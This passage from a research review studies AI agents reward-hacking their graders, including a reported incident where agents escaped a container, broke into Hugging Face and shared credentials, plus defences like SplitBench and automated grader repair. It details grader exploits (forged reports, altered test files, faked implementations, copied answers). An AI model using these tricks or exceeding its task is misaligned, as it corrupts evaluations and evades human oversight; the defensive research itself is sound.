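OpenAI's account differs from METR and Redwood's on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, also described an attempt to steal the answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader.

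To study the agents' motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When asked for one main motive per agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

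The two motives are also hard to tell apart, because a transcript of an earlier run might contain both a solution and evidence of how the grader treated it. The sample covers agents that joined an attack already under way, so it may not reflect the motives of those that started it.

METR's account is still the more convincing explanation of most participants' behavior. Many agents were confident that their tasks had no solution, so they had little reason to steal one. They needed a way to make a false success pass. Solutions would have been more useful to agents with solvable tasks, and OpenAI reports that agents were asking for evaluation material from Hugging Face on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

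Removing stray solutions from the internet would give agents less reason to search for answers, but it wouldn't help against agents trying to learn how the grader works. Both behaviors count as reward hacking, because in each case the agent is trying to pass without carrying out the intended attack.

Neither motive fully explains the agents that gave up their own runs to help others. Their reasoning often mentioned the benefit to "peers" or "the collective", and 21 of the 100 agents were classified as having such a motive. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to the improvised exchange. Reward hacking usually involves a single agent trying to raise its own score, but these agents accepted worse results for themselves to improve others' chances.

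### What changed under production instructions

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few reduced their involvement for ethical reasons, and one avoided the attack entirely. METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

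After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside the task while working on ExploitGym. With the instructions and harness that customers get in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in its research runs, which use short, general instructions. OpenAI reports that the rate also fell below 1% of the research rate with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. It calls the results preliminary.

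The size of the drop suggests that much of the behaviour depended on propensity, since new instructions don't remove a model's hacking skill. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions in general, while ExploitGym's rule mainly concerns how to attack the target. *CheatBench* found a similar sensitivity to wording in GPT-6 Astra, which cheated far less after a two-word reminder.

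But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, and a harness can also affect which tools and routes an agent has, so the result can't be attributed to propensity alone. Testing the new instructions in the old harness would help separate the effects of the two changes.

A hundredfold reduction may also leave a serious risk when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents in the attack, seven would still have taken part. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face login details and shared them with all the others.

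## How well grading can be kept apart from the agent

Better instructions can make an agent less likely to exploit its grading, but they don't remove the opportunities to do so. Designers can try to remove those opportunities by keeping the grading out of the agent's reach. This is fairly easy if the grader only has to read an answer. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. A grader on another machine can compare those moves with the correct ones without running anything the agent made.

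Most coding work is harder to grade because the evaluator has to run the agent's code, so that code acts in the grading environment after the agent has stopped. *BenchShield* describes a task in which the agent had to write a program that plans how a two-legged robot walks, jumps and runs. The grader runs the program and tests the planned movements on a simulated robot. One agent's program also included code to rewrite the file that describes the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which would let nearly any movement pass the physics check. The agent edited only its own program and a scratch file during its run, and the robot file would change later, when the grader ran the program.

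Code that runs during grading can also print a false report, change the tests or interfere with the collection of results. Common evaluation software makes this possible. According to *Who Grades the Agent?*, AISI's Inspect framework keeps its scoring code outside the sandbox, but that code typically runs the agent's work in the sandbox the agent used. The SWE-bench software uses a fresh container but reads the result from the test log, where the agent's code can print its own lines. Organisers of programming contests have long dealt with hostile submissions, but each of those is a single program, whereas an agent submits a whole environment it has modified.

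### Mechanism and policy

Every sandbox combines a mechanism that enforces a boundary with a policy that sets what may cross it. The mechanism is usually a container, which shares the core of the host machine's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own. The policy sets, for example, which files the agent can read, which files go to the grader and which network addresses the agent can reach.

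Another Terminal-Bench task shows why a stronger mechanism may not help. The agent must write one file that works both as a Python program and as a C program. The original tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. Moving the test into a virtual machine would not prevent this, because both versions would still run in the same environment. A change of policy, running the two versions in separate environments, does stop the exploit.

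Even a good policy on which files an agent may access works only if the mechanism enforcing it is sound. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to act outside a container, and no list of permitted files would have prevented that.

A policy can also have gaps that a task's author cannot see. *BenchShield* describes an agent that had no permission to write to the folder where the grader looked for results. The agent discovered that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a login, and used it to put a file in the folder. The grader rejected the file, so the agent scored zero. But the service belonged to the sandbox provider and appeared in none of the task's files, so any benchmark with the same sandbox configuration would have the same gap.

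### What six isolation measures would have blocked

*BenchShield* estimates how much common isolation measures help. It divides the integrity of an evaluation into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected information, such as answers |
| Authority | The agent can't control tests or other parts of the grading |
| Handoff | Only the declared submission passes from the agent to the grader |
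| Reward source | The score comes from the grader, not from something the agent could write |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests don't count as passes |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak information or affect later runs |
| Meaning | A pass means that the agent did the intended task |

The researchers examined 178 tasks in which human reviewers had confirmed reward hacking. For each of 419 exploits, they worked out whether a given measure alone would have made it impossible. A task counted as protected on a dimension only if the measure blocked every exploit that involved that dimension.

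| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed tasks it would protect |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for grading | 82% to 95% on each of the first four dimensions |
| Hiding the grading files until grading begins | Most of what a separate environment achieves on observation |
| Making task files read-only | A third on authority |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half on observation and on authority |
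| Restricting system calls and special privileges | About 2% |
| Blocking network access | About 2% |

Grading in a separate environment prevents far more exploits than any other measure, and it is the only measure with any effect on release and reset. Blocking the network prevents few exploits because most of them used something already on the agent's machine. It would probably prevent a much larger share for agents that search the web for answers.

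These estimates are based on past exploits. Nobody reran the agents with the measures in place, and an agent that is blocked from one exploit may look for another. The shares also apply only to tasks with confirmed exploits, so they don't describe benchmarks in general.

None of the six measures improves how a grader handles errors. A grader that counts a crashed test as a pass will do so however well it is isolated. Fixing this requires changing the grading code to count errors as failures.

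A grader can be completely secure and still accept work that doesn't amount to the intended task. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same telecoms customer. It found the benchmark's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The submission passed all ten tests, even though the grader ran in a separate environment. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same reward. Blocking the network would have prevented the download, but the tests still couldn't distinguish a copied answer from one an agent had worked out.

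### How SplitBench separates running from judging

Grading in a separate environment still runs the agent's code alongside the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?*, by a team at the University of Padua and UC San Diego, presents SplitBench, a framework that separates running the tests from judging their results. In one of its tasks, the agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language that can already take slices of a text or list, so that slices can have a step. A step of two through "abcdef" should give "ace", and a step of minus one should reverse a list.

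The agent works in its own environment, where it edits the source code of the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the project folder with the original and captures the files that changed, leaving out test files and compiled programs. It does not carry over changes the agent made outside the folder or programs the agent left running. This defeats a known exploit in which an agent replaces a download tool that the test set-up uses later.

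SplitBench then puts the changed files into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there. A trusted component called the Oracle runs outside this environment and holds the expected answers. It sends in the test inputs without the answers. A small program called an adapter runs the interpreter on each input and returns the output, such as "ace" or an error message. The Oracle compares these outputs with the expected answers to determine whether the attempt passes.

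In the original task, a single test file held the inputs, the expected values and the comparison, and it ran alongside the agent's code. SplitBench keeps all 109 original inputs but divides them into four groups. It runs each group in a fresh environment and destroys that environment afterwards, so nothing left by one group can affect the next.

The design assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole environment it runs in, including the adapter. Falsely reporting that every test passed would achieve nothing, because the Oracle compares values. The code could make up values, but they would have to be correct for inputs it first receives during grading. If the task is well tested, producing correct values generally means solving the task.

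An agent can also attack through the values its code returns. In an early version of one converted task, the Oracle used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. SplitBench now limits the Oracle's memory. It also checks the size and format of the returned values, and counts a crash, a timeout or a malformed reply as a failure. This deals with the failure-handling problem that the six isolation measures did not address.

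### Moving existing benchmarks to SplitBench

The team tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and in DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in existing software projects. It converted 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, or 180 of 202 in total. Fourteen of the remaining 22 needed something that SplitBench doesn't support, such as a running service, special system privileges or a measurement of speed. The other eight failed for reasons such as size limits or a reference solution that didn't pass its own tests.

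AI agents did most of the conversion. One agent rewrote the grading for a task, and another looked for ways to break it. The second agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, including security problems in 67. The median cost was about $10 per task.

To check that the new graders gave the same results as the old ones, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks and then ran both graders on the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which affected the original grader but not SplitBench. The last involved a program whose behaviour varied with timing.

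The comparison omits seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of errors in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2%. It also omits five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files can't preserve, such as a running server. Neither omission changes the conclusion that most tasks are graded much as before.

During conversion, the agents also prepared 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which is strong evidence that those graders are easy to manipulate. SplitBench accepted none, but this is much weaker evidence that it resists manipulation, because the team included a converted task only after its new grader had rejected every attack prepared for it.

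Some conversions also retain part of the original weakness. DeepSWE tasks often include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. For 87 tasks, SplitBench relies on the original test software's report on these tests, because converting every test would take a lot of work. An agent's code could forge that report and hide damage to an existing feature. The agent could not pass the task by forgery alone, because SplitBench compares values when it tests the new feature.

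### An attacker that knows the grading code

The team then ran a separate test on all 180 converted tasks, instructing Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass without solving the task. In one condition, the model had information about SplitBench's general design. In the other, it could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the expected answers. The model made one attempt per task in each condition.

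| Outcome | General design only | Full grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed through a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |

With the full grading code, attackers passed in 42 of 168 completed attempts (25%). Most of these passes exploited weak tests that SplitBench had inherited from the original benchmarks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in a data set and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so one attacker passed by submitting a file containing every number below ten million. The attacker did not need access to the answer, so hiding it more securely would not have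 prevented this.

Other weak tests failed in similar ways. An agent that had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python submitted Python code that compiled and ran the original COBOL. Another had to build a filter that removes scripts from web pages, but its filter refused any page that contained a script, and the tests ignored refused pages.

The three faked implementations exploited the adapter having to load the agent's code to run it. One task asked for new statistical functions in a data library. The attacker's code passed the test's requests to a different library that already had those functions, so the Oracle received correct values and had no way to check how the code produced them.

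The team itself made the two conversion errors. In the chess task, the attacker read the expected answer in a comment in the Oracle's code. The reviewing agent had approved this conversion, although a careful human reader would probably have noticed the comment. Automated conversion therefore needs a further check by a person or an attacking agent.

None of the passes came through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the test had limits. The attacker was instructed not to escape the container or attack the network controls, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. Even with those instructions, the safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. A persistent attacker would also get more than one try.

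The 75% rejection rate doesn't measure how much SplitBench improved on the original graders, which might have rejected some of the same attempts. In a smaller but more direct comparison, the team had the attacker target the original graders. Of 96 completed attempts, 71 passed, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 on the same files. This comparison probably favours SplitBench, because the attacker designed these exploits for the original graders and safeguards intervened in another 264 attempts.

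### Repairing graders automatically

SplitBench requires someone to rewrite the grading for each task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead move the existing grader to a separate environment and repair it repeatedly. They also ask whether a weaker model can make a grader safe against stronger ones.

One system first runs the task's reference solution in a temporary container and records which files change. This gives an initial list of files that the grader needs from the agent. The list is deliberately broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder. The system then builds a separate environment for the grader and copies in only the listed files.

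A cycle of attack and repair follows, with GPT-5.6 Luna playing both roles on the command-line tasks. As the attacker, it can read the grading code and has three attempts to pass without solving the task. If it succeeds, the repairing agent changes the grading code, the agent's environment or the list of files, and the next attack targets the repaired version. The cycle lasts at most 15 rounds and can end early if the attacker finds nothing more.

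Every repair must pass three checks. A reviewing model confirms that the repair has not changed the task, the system replays known honest solutions, and a new agent tries to solve the task from the instructions alone. In an image-classification task, all 11 known solutions passed after one repair, but the new agent failed because its program needed a file that the repair had removed from the list. The repairing agent put the file back and kept the rest of its changes.

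Zeng and colleagues tested the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with three stronger models. They instructed each model to cheat, gave it three attempts per task, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge which passes were exploits. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Attacker | Could read the grading code | Original grader | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
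| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

Separation alone more than halved the success rates of Sol and Opus 5 when they could not read the grading code, but barely affected attackers that could read it. An attacker that knows what the tests check can design a submission to satisfy them, and separation does little to prevent this because the grader still has to receive the submission.

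The repairs helped in both conditions. Even so, when Opus 5 was told to cheat and could read the repaired code, it succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and at least one of its three attempts worked on 71.6% of the tasks. The corresponding success rates per attempt were 74.2% on tasks from SETA and 81.1% on KernelBench, which asks for faster code for graphics chips.

A task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy shows why repeated attacks are useful. The first version that separated grading from the agent still copied the agent's test files to the grader, so the agent could replace the real tests. The first repair limited the transfer to the one source file that needed fixing. Later submissions used that file to disable a comparison function, invent answers for the known test cases and stop the program before the tests had finished. After a repair for each exploit, Opus 5 failed in all three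 attempts to cheat. A single repair based on attacks against the first version missed the weakness in the comparison function, and Opus 5 cheated successfully in all three attempts.

The gains became smaller with each round. Opus 5's success rate with access to the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, and to 63.1% by the end of the process. Honest success changed little for any of the three models. Without the three checks on repairs, Opus 5's cheating rate would have been lower, at 57.5%, but its honest success rate would have fallen from 91.2% to 71.2%.

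The 63.1% isn't directly comparable with the 25% in SplitBench's test because the studies used different tasks and attackers. Tests also often contain the expected answers, which an attacker that reads them can copy into its submission. SplitBench hid the answers from its attacker even when it revealed the rest of the grading code. This may explain much of the difference, but checking would require running the same attacker on the same tasks with both methods.

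### Weak tests, published answers and permitted services

SplitBench's attacker exploited weak tests in 34 of the 180 tasks. These were 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks and only five of the 112 DeepSWE tasks. Weak tests are therefore much more common in some benchmarks than in others, and better test design can reduce them. Bercovich recommends checking outcomes on examples other than those in the instructions, and running a new feature with a clean copy of the surrounding software. He also warns against tests that demand a particular method, because they reject valid solutions. A designer can easily make this mistake when adding stricter checks to block an exploit.

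Published answers are a separate problem. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are public, including their tests. SplitBench can keep its own copy of the answers secret, but it can't withdraw the public copies. The only reliable protection is to use test inputs that nobody has published, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the benchmark for mistakes.

Network rules usually control which servers an agent can connect to, but not what it does there. An agent allowed to install software from a package server might also store messages there, as OpenAI's agents did. SplitBench closes some of these routes by sending the agent's model requests through a relay that blocks file storage and web search by default. Approving individual requests to every service would give finer control, but the evaluator would have to inspect encrypted traffic.

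### Live systems, speed and flaws in the sandbox

Some tasks have no result that an evaluator can copy into a fresh environment. Bercovich designed a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it running at the login screen. His test searched the virtual disk for particular Windows files and compared a screenshot with reference images. An evaluator might be able to confirm the installation from copied files, but not that the machine was running. SplitBench excludes such tasks. Evaluations of agents that operate a browser or desktop often have the same problem, because the result is the state of a live system.

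Speed is hard to grade for a related reason. The evaluator has to time the agent's code as it runs. In one KernelBench task studied by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker's code gave correct results during the accuracy check and then returned zeros during the timed runs. After the grader was changed to check the timed results too, the code saved one correct answer and returned it each time, which worked because every run used the same input. The next repair supplied new inputs for each run. The grader already ran in a separate container and used an external timing tool, so further isolation would not have solved either problem.

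All of these designs also assume that the sandbox works. SplitBench runs in Docker containers, and a flaw that lets code escape a container could expose the answers and the Oracle. A virtual machine would provide a stronger boundary without changing the rest of the design. Virtual machine software can have flaws too, and the team assumes that maintainers will fix them before agents can use them. That assumption becomes less safe as models get better at finding flaws.

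### What protection costs

The direct costs are modest. Zeng and colleagues estimate that their process cost about $1.45 in model time per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some of the reviewing. Agents took about as long to attempt tasks under SplitBench as with the original set-up. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median was 157 seconds under SplitBench and 152 seconds with the original.

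SplitBench turns off the model provider's web search and discards software that the agent installed outside the project folder. Either restriction could cause an honest attempt to fail. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in both runs with the original graders, compared with 140 and 134 under SplitBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 with the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. The agents solved each task afresh, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The larger drawback may be that SplitBench can't include tasks with live systems or speed targets, so it measures a narrower range of work.

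### Where transcript review helps

A reviewer can use the transcript to check how an agent got its result, which the Oracle can't do. For example, a reviewer would see the telecoms agent downloading the answers and could find the code that faked an implementation in SplitBench's tests. Transcripts also help improve a benchmark, since an exploit in one run may point to a flaw that affects many other runs.

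A transcript may not record what happened during grading. *BenchShield* tested a language model that was given only the task, the transcript and the final result. The model judged 36% of runs correctly, missing 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the honest ones. A method that also used records from the evaluation system was right in 96% of the cases it decided, but it left 18 of 144 cases undecided and wrongly flagged three honest runs.

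The gap between 36% and 96% probably overstates how little transcripts reveal in general. For the fuller method, the researchers chose tasks where checking the task files could not settle whether the agent had cheated. An accuracy below chance also suggests that the sample was unusually difficult or that the model applied a different definition. In *Terminal Wrench*, a monitor that could read the agents' reasoning did much better.

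*Who Grades the Agent?* recommends that transcript reviews inform a human decision, not change the score automatically. The agent writes much of its transcript, so if a model's reading of it affects the score, the agent has another way to influence its grade. Training could make this worse by rewarding whatever persuades the reviewer, as Wong and colleagues found. An automatic penalty would also punish honest agents whenever the reviewer wrongly flagged them.

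*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses a model to set the score. Its benchmark, from the company Surge AI, has 60 software tasks that test an agent's judgement as well as its code. Of the criteria that can fail an attempt, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had checked. Ordinary tests can't measure these, so a model reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and decides whether the agent met each criterion.

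This grading runs in the agent's own container. To limit the risk, the benchmark restricts network access, withholds the criteria until the agent has finished, and shows the grader any changes to the tests. These precautions protect the criteria, but the agent can still influence the transcript and the environment that the grader inspects.

Three other candidate graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85% to 86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. That is respectable accuracy for questions of judgement, but it doesn't show how the graders would handle a transcript designed to mislead them. Each task has, on average, about six criteria on which an attempt can fail, so one wrong verdict may change the result. Bercovich reports that the rules for Terminal-Bench 3 allow model judges only in rare cases, and only if the designer can show that they almost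 never make mistakes. Engineers who disagree on about one verdict in seven would not meet that standard either, which is a good reason to report such judgements separately from a score based on tests.
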